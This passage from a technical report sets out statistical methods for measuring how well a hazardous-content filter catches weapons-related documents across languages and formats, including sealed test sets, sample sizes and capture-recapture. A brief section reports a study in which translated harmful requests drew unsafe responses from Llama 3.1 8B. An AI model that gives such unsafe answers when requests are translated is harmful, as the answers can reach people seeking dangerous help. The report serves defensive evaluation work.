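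The documents for the Hindi cells should include pages by Hindi authors as well as translations. A translated page usually starts as clean digital text in a common font, while many real Hindi scans come from old books, typewritten reports or photocopies. If the team scans only its own translations, the measured recall will be too high, because the text will be easier than native Hindi and the pages will be easier to read than real scans.

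## Checking the stand-ins against a small set of real hazards

A paired test on harmless documents predicts a filter's recall on hazards only if changing the language or format hurts the filter's performance about as much on hazardous documents as on harmless ones. A team can check this with a sealed set, a small collection of real hazardous documents kept in a controlled environment that releases only scores.

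### Why hazardous text may lose more or less

Suppose a filter blocks documents that score above 0.5, and Hindi wording lowers every score by 0.2. A harmless biology page that scores 0.6 in English drops to 0.4, so the filter no longer blocks it. A weapons protocol that scores 0.9 drops to 0.7 and is still blocked. Recall would be much lower in Hindi than in English on the proxy set, but nearly the same on real hazards.

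The proxy set can also understate how much recall falls in another language. A classifier may recognise ordinary biology by common words that it has seen in many languages, but recognise a dangerous procedure by rarer phrases. If the developer's hazardous training examples were nearly all in English, the classifier may recognise those phrases only in English. Recall in Hindi would then fall a little on the proxy set and a lot on real hazards. This is a realistic concern, since the Frontier Model Forum says that safety training for models rarely takes place outside English and, when it does, covers only a handful of well-resourced languages.

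Text extraction doesn't depend on whether a document is dangerous. If an extractor can't read 30% of the Hindi scans in a proxy set, it should fail on about the same share of hazardous Hindi scans, provided the proxies match the hazards in length and image quality. A team whose paired tests trace nearly all of a loss to extraction therefore learns little by testing on real hazards, and can save them for combinations of language and format where the classifier causes much of the loss.

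### Holding the set and running the filter

A sealed set might contain 40 documents per cell. The developer can hold it, but outsiders would then have to trust its account of the results, and its engineers might train the filter on the same documents. The Frontier Model Forum suggests AI safety and security institutes as partners because they are publicly funded and can bring together native-speaking experts and provide secure infrastructure.

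Collectors should look for documents in the places the AI system searches, and in the original language and format where possible. They shouldn't use the filter to find them, because the set would then contain only documents the filter catches. Two experts should label each document separately under the filter's written policy before anyone runs the filter, so that its decisions can't influence them. If the holder keeps only the documents both experts agree on, it should record how many it dropped, since those were probably the hardest to label.

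The developer installs the filter where the documents are held, because sending the documents to the developer's online service could leave copies in logs and caches. The whole chain, including language identification, text extraction and any keyword list, has to run on a machine with no outside connection. If the filter normally calls a translation service or a classifier on another server, the developer has to install that on the machine too.

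Staff then run marker files and part of the proxy set through the installed copy. If the copy flags a different share of the proxy documents than the live filter does, something is wrong with the installation, and staff can fix it before they open a hazardous file. They then run the sealed set, count the flagged documents in each cell, and delete the extracted text and temporary files.

The holder releases the number of documents flagged and the total for each cell, along with the filter's version and threshold. Even with only these counts, a developer who tries 20 versions of a filter and keeps the one with the highest count has partly fitted it to those 40 documents. To reduce this, the holder can limit the number of runs and replace some of the documents from time to time. The Forum also recommends scheduled renewal, to limit contamination through training data.

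### Export law, leaks and scarce staff

A sealed set is hard to extend to more languages because of the constraints the Frontier Model Forum described in July 2026: export controls, unvetted services and a shortage of people with both language and weapons expertise.

Export controls may require extra legal oversight and separate handling procedures for each language. United States rules can treat showing controlled technical data to a foreign national as an export, even inside the country, so the best available reader of Farsi might need a licence. The rules largely exempt information that is already public, so lawyers may clear documents from the open web. The experts' notes on which details make a document dangerous aren't public, so the holder should ask the lawyers about them separately.

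The holder has to run the translation model and the labelling software inside the controlled environment to prevent leaks. Documents by native authors need no translation, but someone still has to be able to read them.

Staffing is hard because the holder needs people with a rare combination of skills for very few hours. Suppose the set has 40 documents in each of five languages, and two people label each one. At half an hour per reading, the 400 readings take only 200 hours, but the holder needs ten people who know both the language and the weapons involved and have permission to see the documents. If it can't find them, it can pair a linguist with a weapons expert. The linguist translates each document aloud, and the expert asks about the passages that matter. This takes twice the staff time and could miss subtle points, but each person needs only one of the two skills.

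Alternatively, institutes in several countries could each hold a sealed set in their own languages. The developer would send each institute a copy of the filter and get back only counts, so no hazardous document would cross a border. Government institutes have already divided up multilingual work on less dangerous subjects, such as privacy and crime, in the joint exercise led by Singapore. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* lists among the limitations a lack of detailed, standardised grading rules and subjectivity in grading and translation.

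Institutes that label weapons documents separately would face the same problem, and a difference in their labelling would look like a difference in recall between languages. The institutes could first label a few dozen harmless English documents under their common policy and compare the results. A developer may also refuse to give its filter to several governments.

### Re-rendering documents the filter has already blocked

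The team can find real hazards among the documents that a filter in use has already blocked. It can move a random sample of these into the controlled environment, where experts pick out the real hazards. The team then makes Hindi or scanned versions of those hazards there and runs them through the filter. If precision is 45%, as in the invented example at the start, the experts have to read about 90 blocked documents to find 40 hazards.

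This lets the team run a paired test on real hazards without searching for dangerous documents in every language. But it creates a new hazardous file for every added language and format, and translating a protocol that existed only in English into Hindi also lets new readers understand it. The team should check the translations, run the test, and then delete the new versions, keeping only the filter's decisions.

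The sample is also biased, because every document in it is one that the filter caught in its original form. What the team measures is the share of caught documents that the filter still catches in Hindi. Recall in Hindi also depends on the documents that the filter missed in English:

R_Hindi = R_English × k + (1 − R_English) × m

Here k is the share of documents caught in English whose Hindi versions the filter also flags, and m is the same share for documents it missed in English. The test measures k, but m is unknown and could be anything from 0 to 1. If English recall is 0.95 and k is 0.74, recall on the Hindi versions is between 0.70 and 0.75. If English recall is only 0.60, the same k gives a range of 0.44 to 0.84. True recall is probably in the lower part of the range, because a document the filter missed in English is unlikely to be easier to catch in Hindi.

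The method is therefore informative only if the filter already has high recall in the original language. The team can't measure that recall from blocked documents, so it needs a sealed set of English hazards that it found without using the filter. Cleared experts are at least easier to find for English than for other languages.

### How DNA screening and child protection handle the problem

Companies that make DNA to order screen their orders for potentially dangerous sequences. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested the screening software in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. Because their test data would have been risky to publish in full, they placed the sensitive data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit that sorts the material into tiers by hazard. Researchers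 who want access tell IBBIS who they are and what they plan to do, and approved users sign an agreement before they receive anything.

Under this scheme, other researchers can repeat the work and find mistakes in it, which outsiders can't do with a sealed set, but every approved request creates another copy. People testing a hazard filter could combine the two approaches by publishing the counts and giving approved researchers the labelling policy and a description of each document, without ever releasing the documents.

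Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, argues for protecting the biological data used to train AI models in tiers, with security matched to the risk of each kind of data. She leaves open whether controls should cover only data on human pathogens or a wider range. The holder of a sealed set has to make a similar choice about what to include. A narrow set is easier to protect, but it doesn't measure recall on the categories it leaves out.

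The problem is harder in child protection, because possessing the test material is usually a crime. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that the law barred companies from testing whether an AI model could produce child sexual abuse images, or exposed them to significant legal risk if they tried. Developers therefore couldn't tell when their safeguards failed.

To address this, section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows a minister to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to a list of offences, including possession of indecent photographs of children. The regulations may set conditions, charge fees, allow the minister to suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and punish breaches with a fine. The memorandum says the conditions belong in regulations because they are likely to be technical and will have to change as AI does. MLex's *AI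 developers to face new UK testing rules* (2025) reported that approved testers could include bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works to remove child abuse images from the internet. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) reported that the government also planned an expert group to oversee data protection, prevent leaks and support testers who might find the work distressing.

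The power has been in force since 29 June 2026, but the government doesn't appear to have made any regulations under it by early October, so testers can't yet rely on the defence. The Act defines testing as finding out whether a technology can create prohibited material, or whether someone made or adapted it for that purpose, so testing whether a detection filter recognises existing images probably falls outside the definition. The useful precedent for hazard filters is the use of named testers who work under enforceable conditions, but a law on weapons information would have to mention filters explicitly.

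UK border checks come closer to testing against a sealed set. *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a UK government factsheet on the Act's child protection measures, describes a police database of millions of known abuse files. Software can check a phone against it in about 15 seconds and alert the officer to a match without showing the image. The check can't detect abuse images that aren't yet in the database, and a test on blocked documents has a similar limitation.

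### From a proxy gap to an estimate for real hazards

Suppose a filter's recall on English web pages is 0.95 for a sealed set and 0.93 for a proxy set. Its recall on the Hindi version of the proxy set is 0.70. The team can predict recall on hazardous Hindi pages in two simple ways.

It can scale by ratio. Recall on real English hazards is 0.95 / 0.93 times recall on the English proxy set, so the team multiplies the Hindi proxy figure by the same ratio:

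0.70 × 0.95 / 0.93 = 0.72

The adjustment can also use odds, the number of documents flagged for each one missed. In English, the odds are 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 for real hazards and 0.93 / 0.07 = 13.3 for the proxy set, so the real odds are 1.43 times higher. The odds on the Hindi proxy set are 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.33. Multiplying by 1.43 gives 3.34, or a recall of 3.34 / 4.34 = 0.77. This method is called shifting the log-odds because multiplying the odds by a constant adds a constant to their logarithm.

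The methods make different assumptions about why the filter does worse in Hindi. Scaling by ratio is appropriate when the loss occurs before the classifier. For example, if a language identification fault stops a quarter of Hindi pages from reaching the classifier, the filter misses a quarter of both the proxies and the hazards it would otherwise have caught. Shifting the log-odds is appropriate when the classifier gives all Hindi text lower scores. Documents that score far above the threshold in English mostly stay above it in Hindi, so the catch rate falls less for hazards, which the filter catches more easily than proxies.

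A team that has traced its misses to particular stages can predict recall stage by stage. Suppose 80% of the Hindi proxy pages reach the classifier, which flags 87.5% of them, and that all the English pages reach it. The 80% stays the same, and the log-odds shift raises the 87.5% to 91%. The predicted recall is then 0.80 × 0.91 = 0.73.

Suppose the filter flags 28 of 40 hazardous Hindi pages from a sealed set. Measured recall is then 0.70, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 0.82 (the next section explains how to calculate the interval). The table shows how many pages the filter would flag on average under three assumptions about its true recall.

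| True recall on hazardous Hindi pages | Expected number flagged out of 40 |
|---|---|
| 0.95, the same as in English | 38 |
| 0.77, from shifting the log-odds | About 31 |
| 0.72, from scaling by ratio | About 29 |

The result rules out equal recall in the two languages. If true recall were 0.95, the filter would flag 28 or fewer pages less than once in a million such tests. But the test is too small to distinguish the two predictions, which differ by only about two pages. If true recall were 0.77, the filter would still flag 28 or fewer about one time in five. Reliably telling 0.77 from 0.72 would take several hundred hazardous Hindi pages, and the difference is unlikely to justify collecting them. The team can report that recall on hazardous Hindi pages is probably between 0.55 and 0.82 and that the proxy set was not misleading.

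The predictions also depend on the English figure, which is uncertain. If the 0.95 came from 38 of 40 sealed English pages, its 95% interval runs from 0.83 to 0.99. Using those two values gives Hindi predictions from 0.63 to 0.74 by ratio and from 0.47 to 0.93 by log-odds. Odds change quickly near a recall of 1, so the log-odds method needs a precise English figure. Adding English hazards to the sealed set may therefore improve the predictions for every other language without requiring more linguists.

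The interval accounts only for chance in drawing 40 pages, not for the possibility that the pages the experts found differ from the hazardous Hindi pages the AI system would retrieve. The English and Hindi sealed pages are also different documents, so part of the gap between them may come from their subjects.

Most cells will never have a sealed set, so the team should choose the few that do to help test predictions for the rest. It could choose Hindi web pages because the classifier causes much of the loss there, Russian web pages because they add another script, and English scans to see whether extraction affects hazards and proxies alike. If the predictions are roughly right in all three, the team has some reason to trust them for Russian scans. The predictions could still be wrong there, for example if hazardous Russian scans are mostly old typewritten reports.

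The most useful result may be a clear disagreement between the real hazards and the stand-ins' predictions. If the filter had flagged only 18 of the 40 Hindi pages, the interval would run from 0.31 to 0.60, below both predictions. Someone with clearance would then have to read the 22 missed pages inside the environment to find out which stage missed them. That person could report, for example, that 15 of the 22 never reached the classifier because the keyword list had passed them, without revealing any of the pages' contents. The developer could then add Hindi terms from published near-hazard papers to the list, and the holder could rerun the test on hazardous pages not used in the diagnosis.

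## How many documents are needed, and what live traffic can show

In the last example, with 40 sealed Hindi pages, the estimate of the filter's recall ranged from 0.55 to 0.82. The width of this range depends mostly on the number of positives in the cell, so a team can calculate how many positives it needs before collecting any.

### The interval around a measured recall

If a filter flags a share p of n positive documents, the simplest 95% interval for its recall is

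p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

To measure a recall of about 0.90 to within 0.03, the team sets 1.96 × √(0.09 / n) equal to 0.03, which gives n = 384 documents. Halving the margin requires four times as many. Measuring a recall nearer 0.5 also requires more, as the table shows.

| Recall | Positives for ±0.10 | Positives for ±0.05 | Positives for ±0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 35 | 138 | 384 |
| 0.70 | 81 | 323 | 896 |
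| 0.50 | 96 | 384 | 1,067 |

These counts include only positives. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), a critique of sampling claims in legal document review, notes that a "margin of error of ±5% at a 95% confidence level" just means a random sample of 385 documents. If 1% of the documents are hazardous, that sample contains about four hazards. Even if the filter flagged all four, its true recall could be as low as 0.51.

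The simple formula fails for small samples and for recall near 1. If a filter flags 40 documents out of 40, the formula gives 1.00 ± 0, which is absurd. The Wilson interval avoids this, and it is the one behind the range of 0.55 to 0.82:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 40 out of 40 it gives 0.91 to 1.

If a filter misses none of the n test documents in a cell, the rule of three puts its true miss rate below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If the filter misses a share m of the hazards in a cell, the chance that it flags all n test documents is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 0.05 gives m ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026), a study of searches that select documents for people to review, lists the exact sample sizes. With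 no misses, 29 documents are enough to show a miss rate of at most 10%, 59 are enough for 5%, 149 for 2% and 299 for 1%.

To claim a recall of at least 0.95, a team needs 59 positives if the filter misses none and 93 if it misses one. A team that sees one miss in 59 can't add 34 documents and then make the claim, because it would be deciding when to stop by looking at the results. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes the same fault in legal review, where using one sample both to decide when to stop and to report the result biases the reported interval. The team should fix the number of documents before it sees any results.

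### Planning the grid

Twenty languages and eight formats make 160 cells. At 384 positives each, the full grid takes 61,440 documents.

A smaller plan measures English in all eight formats and plain text in all twenty languages. That makes 27 cells, since English plain text belongs to both groups, and takes 10,368 documents. The team then adds 20 combined cells, such as Hindi scans or Arabic recordings, with 100 documents each. This brings the total to 12,368 documents, about a fifth of what the full grid needs, and leaves 113 cells untested.

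The saving depends on where the documents come from. If the team translates the same 384 English proxies into every language, both plans need the same 7,296 translations. The smaller plan saves only the work of converting the files and checking the results, which is considerable when people have to photograph printouts or read pages aloud. If the documents are by native authors, someone has to find and label the files for each cell, so the smaller plan saves close to the full four fifths.

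A combined cell of 100 documents gives a rough estimate of the share the filter flags. If the filter flags 90, the interval runs from 0.83 to 0.94, and if it flags 40, from 0.31 to 0.50. That is precise enough to find a cell where the filter has mostly stopped working, which is the main purpose of these cells.

One reasonable way to choose the 20 cells is to take the ten where text extraction looks weakest and draw the other ten at random from the rest. Testing only the cells the team expects to be worst would show how bad the filter can get, but it would be a poor test of predictions for ordinary cells.

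### Predicting an untested cell

The two methods for predicting recall on real hazards from proxies, scaling by ratio and shifting the log-odds, can also predict recall for a combination of language and format. In the earlier invented example, with web pages in place of plain text, the filter's topical stage has rates of 0.95 on English web pages, 0.82 on Hindi web pages and 0.80 on English scans. Scaling by ratio gives 0.69 for Hindi scans, as before. With 384 documents behind each of the three rates, this prediction has a margin of about 0.05 from chance alone. Shifting the log-odds instead gives odds of 4.56 × 4 / 19 = 0.96, or a rate of 0.49.

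The gap between 0.69 and 0.49 is much larger than the margin of error from sampling, so the choice of method matters more here than the sample size. The methods nearly agree when both losses are small. If recall starts at 0.95, and the language alone lowers it to 0.92 and the format alone lowers it to 0.93, the ratio method predicts 0.90 for the combination and the log-odds method predicts 0.89. A team can trust predictions for cells where each change lowers recall only slightly, and should test cells where both lower it a lot.

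Both methods assume that the format does the same damage in every language. That assumption fails when the extractor reads one script much worse than another, as in the earlier example, where the true rate for Hindi scans was about 0.40. A test of 100 such scans would probably show that the ratio method's prediction is too high, because 40 flagged scans give an interval that ends at 0.50. The log-odds prediction of 0.49 would fall just inside that interval, but only by chance, since the method doesn't account for how the extractor handles Devanagari.

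Measuring extraction directly in each cell gives a better prediction. The team needs only files whose text it already knows, so it can do this in all 160 cells without labels or experts. In the earlier example, this method correctly predicts 0.40 for Hindi scans.

The team can then use the 20 combined cells to judge how far to trust the remaining predictions. Suppose 16 of the cells come within 0.07 of the predicted rate, about what chance would produce, and the other four, all photographs of non-Latin scripts, fall 0.25 below it. The team should test every cell with photographs of non-Latin scripts, because it has no usable prediction for them. It can keep its other predictions, with a margin at least as wide as the errors it observed.

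### Borrowing strength from related languages

With 100 documents in each cell, some languages will look bad by chance. Partial pooling reduces this noise by moving each language's measured recall part of the way towards the average of a group of similar languages:

estimate = w × (own rate) + (1 − w) × (group average), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here σ² is the variance due to chance in one cell, roughly p(1 − p)/n, and τ² is the variance of true recall between languages in the group. Suppose the filter's average recall on scans is 0.70 across a group of languages that use Devanagari, and true recall has a standard deviation of 0.05 between languages. The filter flags 58 of 100 Nepali scans. Then σ² is 0.0021 and τ² is 0.0025, so w is 0.54 and the estimate for Nepali is 0.63. With only 20 Nepali scans and the same 58% flagged, w would be 0.19 and the estimate 0.68. With 100 scans and a standard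 deviation of 0.15 between languages, w would be 0.91 and the estimate 0.59.

The languages in a group should share whatever causes the losses. For scans this is probably the script, because the extractor's errors depend on it. For plain text it may be how much text in each language the classifier saw in training, so Hindi might belong with Indonesian rather than Nepali. The team also has to estimate τ from the data, and with three or four languages that estimate is very rough.

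The greater risk is that partial pooling raises the estimates for the worst cells, which matter most if someone is looking for a gap in the filter. If the true figure for Nepali scans is 0.58, pooling understates the problem. The team can use the pooled estimates to decide where to collect more documents, but should also publish each cell's own count and interval. For Nepali scans, that interval is 0.48 to 0.67.

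### What a few hundred results can support

A coarser form of pooling is to group all the non-English languages and test only whether the group differs from English. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, did this on a laptop in about two hours. The test covered a chatbot's own refusals rather than a filter, but the statistics would be the same for a filter.

Gaikwad machine-translated 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. He sent the English originals and the translations to Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model, and used a small classifier to label each response safe or unsafe. He then left out 25 copyright requests because the model could reproduce song lyrics in English but couldn't write fluent Yoruba, so those requests measured ability rather than safety. None of the remaining 75 requests drew an unsafe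 response in English. In each of the other languages, between five and eight did, for a total of 35 unsafe responses out of 375, or 9.3%.

If the six languages were equally safe, the probability of this few or fewer of the unsafe responses being in English would be 0.0013 (one-sided Fisher exact test).

The 375 results aren't independent, since they come from the same 75 requests, and a request that gets an unsafe response in Hindi may well get one in Bengali. This doesn't weaken the comparison with English. If language made no difference, each of the 35 unsafe responses would be equally likely to be in any of the six languages. The chance that none would be in English is then at most (5/6)³⁵, or 0.0017, and it is smaller if several of them come from the same request.

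Repeating the same 75 requests in five languages makes the 9.3% less precise. With 375 independent requests, the interval would be 6.8% to 12.7%. If every request had the same outcome in all five languages, there would be only 75 independent observations, and the interval would be about 5% to 18%. The correct width is somewhere between these two.

These results are too imprecise to rank the five languages. Swahili had eight unsafe responses and Tagalog five, but their intervals, 5% to 20% and 3% to 15%, largely overlap. The results also don't show that English is perfectly safe, because 0 unsafe responses in 75 is consistent with an unsafe rate of up to 4% by the rule of three.

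Statistical tests account only for chance, and a classifier that is less accurate in Yoruba could produce a gap by itself. No Yoruba speaker checked the labels. Gaikwad calls the experiment an existence proof and says it can't separate translation errors, classifier errors and real differences in the model. A filter team can use the same small design, 75 proxies in English and in five other languages, as a first check, and move to larger cells if the pooled result shows a gap.

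### Sampling the documents that the filter let through

The grid measures recall on documents that testers chose. Live traffic, the documents an AI system retrieves for its users, would show recall on the hazards that occur in practice. But this traffic is much harder to use because hazards are rare and nobody knows which documents the filter missed.

Suppose the system retrieves 10 million documents in a month, and experts confirm that 1,500 of the documents the filter flagged are hazardous. To calculate recall, the team also needs to know how many hazardous documents the filter did not flag.

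Reading more of the flagged documents can't show how many hazardous documents the filter missed. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove this by comparing two cases in which the flagged documents are identical. In one, every unflagged document is harmless, and in the other, every unflagged document is hazardous. A team that reads only flagged documents would see the same thing in both cases, so no calculation on those documents can put an upper limit on the number of misses.

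The team therefore draws 10,000 unflagged documents at random and has people read them. They find no hazard. By the rule of three, the share of hazards among unflagged documents is below 3 in 10,000, which still allows about 3,000 misses in 10 million. Recall is guaranteed only to be above

1,500 / (1,500 + 3,000) = 33%

The result reflects the size of the sample, though it sounds alarming. A sample of 10,000 would contain none of the missed hazards 86% of the time if the filter missed 150 (a recall of 0.91), and 22% of the time if it missed 1,500 (a recall of 0.50). Finding none is therefore weak evidence for either recall.

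The method comes from litigation, where each side has to search its files for documents relevant to the case. Lawyers check the search by sampling what it left behind, a practice they call elusion sampling. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) describes the usual estimate. Reviewers take random samples from the retrieved and unretrieved documents, calculate the share that is relevant in each, and multiply by the size of each group:

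recall = N₁p₁ / (N₁p₁ + N₀p₀)

Because p₀ is zero in the example, this estimate would be 100%, so the team needs to report a lower limit with it.

Elusion sampling works better in law because relevant documents are common. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give an example with 100,000 sentences, of which a search selects 30,000. Reviewers read 300 of the rest and find nothing relevant, then read 500 of those selected and find 100 relevant. These 800 labels guarantee a recall of at least 85.3%, because the search found at least 4,983 relevant sentences and missed at most 853. A single relevant sentence among the 300 would have raised the limit on missed sentences to 1,287. In the hazard example, the filter finds only 1,500 hazards in 10 million documents, so even a tiny proportion of hazards among the unflagged documents can mean that it missed more than it found.

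To guarantee a recall of 0.90, the team would have to show that the filter missed at most 167 hazards, which takes about 180,000 unflagged documents with no hazard among them. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no method can do much better without assumptions about where the misses are. Even if an audit chose each document based on the previous labels, it would need about 54,000 documents on average to give a perfect filter this guarantee at least 19 times in 20.

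The team can spread the reading over time. If it reads 10,000 unflagged documents in each of 18 similar months and finds no hazards, the upper limit is 3,000 misses against 27,000 confirmed hazards, which again gives a lower limit of 0.90 on recall. The filter has to stay the same throughout, which is unlikely for a product that changes every few weeks. Its true recall also has to be well above 0.90, because with a recall of 0.91 the team would get through all 18 months without finding a hazard only about 7% of the time.

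### Having a model read the sample

A language model could read 180,000 documents cheaply. Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, already measures rule-breaking content this way (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). It uses a model to label 10,000 to 100,000 items a day for each policy and calculates the share of views that went to violating content.

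When violations are rare, false alarms make up a larger share of what a labeller flags, so Dobi and colleagues tune theirs mainly to avoid them. If a labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless documents and the filter missed 150 hazards in 10 million documents, a sample of 180,000 would contain about three hazards and produce about 180 false alarms. Experts could read all 183 of those documents.

The labeller's own misses are harder to deal with. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that the limit on misses must be divided by the lowest share of hazards the labeller might catch. If that share is 0.8, the 3,000 possible misses in the first example become 3,750, and guaranteed recall falls from 33% to 29%. But a model that labels documents for hazards is itself a hazard filter. Its recall on Hindi scans is just as uncertain as that of the filter under test, and if it can't read them, a larger sample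 won't help.

### Sampling by the classifier's score

Most unflagged documents are recipes, news and product pages, so the team can group the unflagged documents by classifier score and read more of those just below the threshold. It then weights each group by its true size so the extra reading doesn't distort the total.

Using classifier scores to choose samples has made estimates more precise in other fields. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tested this on a classifier that finds paragraphs about wages in notes of a central bank's talks with firms. Over 1,000 simulated samples, the reported spread of the recall estimate was 0.034 with random sampling and 0.014 with equal numbers from ten score groups. In production at Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues found 6 to 11 times as many violations in samples weighted by classifier score as in samples weighted only by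 views.

A poor classifier wastes effort but doesn't bias the result, because people still make the final decision on every sampled item. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) makes this point in proposing the method for platforms that have to report recall.

It can waste a lot. In the same example, suppose 100,000 of the unflagged documents scored just below the threshold and 9.9 million scored lower. The team reads 5,000 from each group and finds ten hazards in the first and none in the second.

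| Unflagged documents | Number | Read | Hazards found | Estimated misses | Misses still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 100,000 | 5,000 | 10 | 200 | Several hundred |
| Lower scores | 9,900,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | About 5,900 |

A random sample of 10,000 would have included only about 100 documents from the first group and probably none of its hazards. The team now knows of about 200 misses that a lower threshold could catch, and its best estimate of recall is 1,500 / 1,700, or 0.88. But guaranteed recall falls to about 20%, because half as many documents came from the large group, which could therefore contain twice as many undetected hazards.

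The most serious failures would be in the low-scoring group. If the extractor returns an empty string for a Hindi scan, the classifier gives the scan a score near zero, or no score, however dangerous it is. Dobi and colleagues give unscored items a typical score so that the sample can include them. A hazard-filter team could also form separate groups for files with little or no extracted text, unidentified languages, and scripts that the classifier rarely saw in training.

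Sampling that favors high-scoring items too strongly can make estimates less precise. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues drew items with a probability that rose with a power of the score. Using the score itself made the interval 46% narrower than ignoring the score, but using its fourth power made the interval 2.9 times wider than using the score itself. With the fourth power, a violation with a low score rarely enters the sample, and when it does, it represents a very large number of items.

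Waldetoft, Torgander and Magnusson (2025), in *Prediction-powered estimators for finite population statistics in highly imbalanced textual data*, face almost the same problem as a filter team. Swedish police file about 1.5 million reports a year and flag a few thousand as possible hate crimes. Experts read the flagged reports, of which 56% were hate crimes in 2022, but nobody knows how many hate crimes the police failed to flag. The researchers trained a classifier on past expert labels and used its scores to choose which reports to sample. For training, they had to assume that randomly chosen reports outside the experts' set weren't hate crimes. Few of these labels are wrong because hate crimes are rare, but the errors may teach the classifier to give low scores to the kinds of hate crime that the police overlook.

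One sample can cover many cells if the team records each document's language and format. Dobi and colleagues similarly split a single daily sample by country and other segments. But the counts soon become too small. If Hindi scans are 0.1% of traffic, a random sample of 10,000 documents contains about ten. Even if none of those is hazardous, up to a quarter of all unflagged Hindi scans could be hazardous. The team can use live traffic to check a filter's overall performance, but not to replace the grid.

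### Using a second detector

A second detector gives another estimate of how many hazards the filter misses, without anyone reading thousands of harmless documents. Suppose detector A is the filter and detector B is a different classifier running on the same traffic. Experts read everything that either one flags and confirm that A flagged 80 hazards and B flagged 60, with 48 flagged by both.

B's 60 hazards act as a test set for A. A caught 48 of them, so its recall is 48 / 60 = 0.80. If A's 80 hazards are 80% of the total, there are 100 in all:

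total = (flagged by A × flagged by B) / flagged by both = 80 × 60 / 48 = 100

The two detectors together found 92 different hazards, and there are an estimated eight more that neither found. The recall figure comes from only 60 documents, so its interval is wide, from 0.68 to 0.88.

This is the capture-recapture method. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) says that Petersen devised it in 1896 to count fish migrating into the Limfjord in Denmark, and that Lincoln devised it independently in 1930 to count waterfowl. The paper shows that the method works for any search by two or more people or systems, but that the most widely used formulas often underestimate the total. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) discusses the same calculation for two inspectors looking for defects.

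The method assumes that A is as likely to catch the hazards B caught as the ones B missed. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) states a stronger condition, that every item is equally likely to be captured. Neither assumption is likely to hold for two text classifiers. If the traffic also contained 50 hazardous Hindi scans that neither detector could read, the counts of 80, 60 and 48 would be the same. A's estimated recall would still be 0.80, but its true recall would be 80 / 150, or 0.53.

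The estimate is too high even when the blind spot is partial. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, each detector catches 90% of English hazards and 30% of Hindi ones, and within each language their misses are independent.

| | True hazards | A flags | B flags | Both flag | Estimated total | Estimated recall of A | True recall of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100 | 90 | 90 | 81 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
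| Hindi | 100 | 30 | 30 | 9 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Both languages together | 200 | 120 | 120 | 90 | 160 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Calculating each language separately gives the right answers, while combining the languages first overstates A's recall by 15 points. The team should therefore split the counts by language and format wherever there are enough hazards. Splitting doesn't help with a cell in which neither detector flags anything, because the formula becomes zero divided by zero. Such a cell may contain no hazards, or many that both detectors missed.

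The best choice for B is a detector that fails for different reasons than A does. Two classifiers trained on English text that use the same extractor will miss many of the same documents. A model that reads page images directly, a keyword list written by native speakers, or a search by cleared experts would be less likely to miss the same documents as A. B can have low recall as long as it finds enough hazards to make the comparison precise.

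### Correcting many cheap results with a few good ones

Prediction-powered inference combines a large number of cheap, possibly biased results with a small number of reliable ones. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimate in this form:

estimate = λ × (average cheap result on the large set) + average of (reliable result − λ × cheap result) on the small set

The second term estimates the error in the cheap results and corrects for it, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the cheap results are biased. Setting λ to 0 removes the effect of the cheap results, so a well-chosen λ makes the estimate at least as precise as one from the small set alone.

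A hazard-filter team could use this for translated proxies. Suppose it has 500 English documents, machine-translates all of them into Hindi, and pays people to translate 100. The filter flags 88% of the 400 that have only a machine translation. Of the 100 with both versions, it flags 86 machine translations and 79 human ones. With λ set to 1, the estimated recall on human translations is

0.88 + (0.79 − 0.86) = 0.81

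If the decisions differ on 11 of the 100 pairs, the margin is about 0.07, compared with 0.08 from the human translations alone. About 26 more human translations would give the same precision. Reducing λ to 0.6 narrows the margin to about 0.065. The gain is larger when the two versions nearly always get the same decision, and disappears when the decisions are unrelated.

The method doesn't solve the problem of rare misses in live traffic. If a model labels every unflagged document and experts check 10,000 at random, the correction depends on the experts finding hazards that the model missed. If they find none, about 3,000 could still remain, as before.

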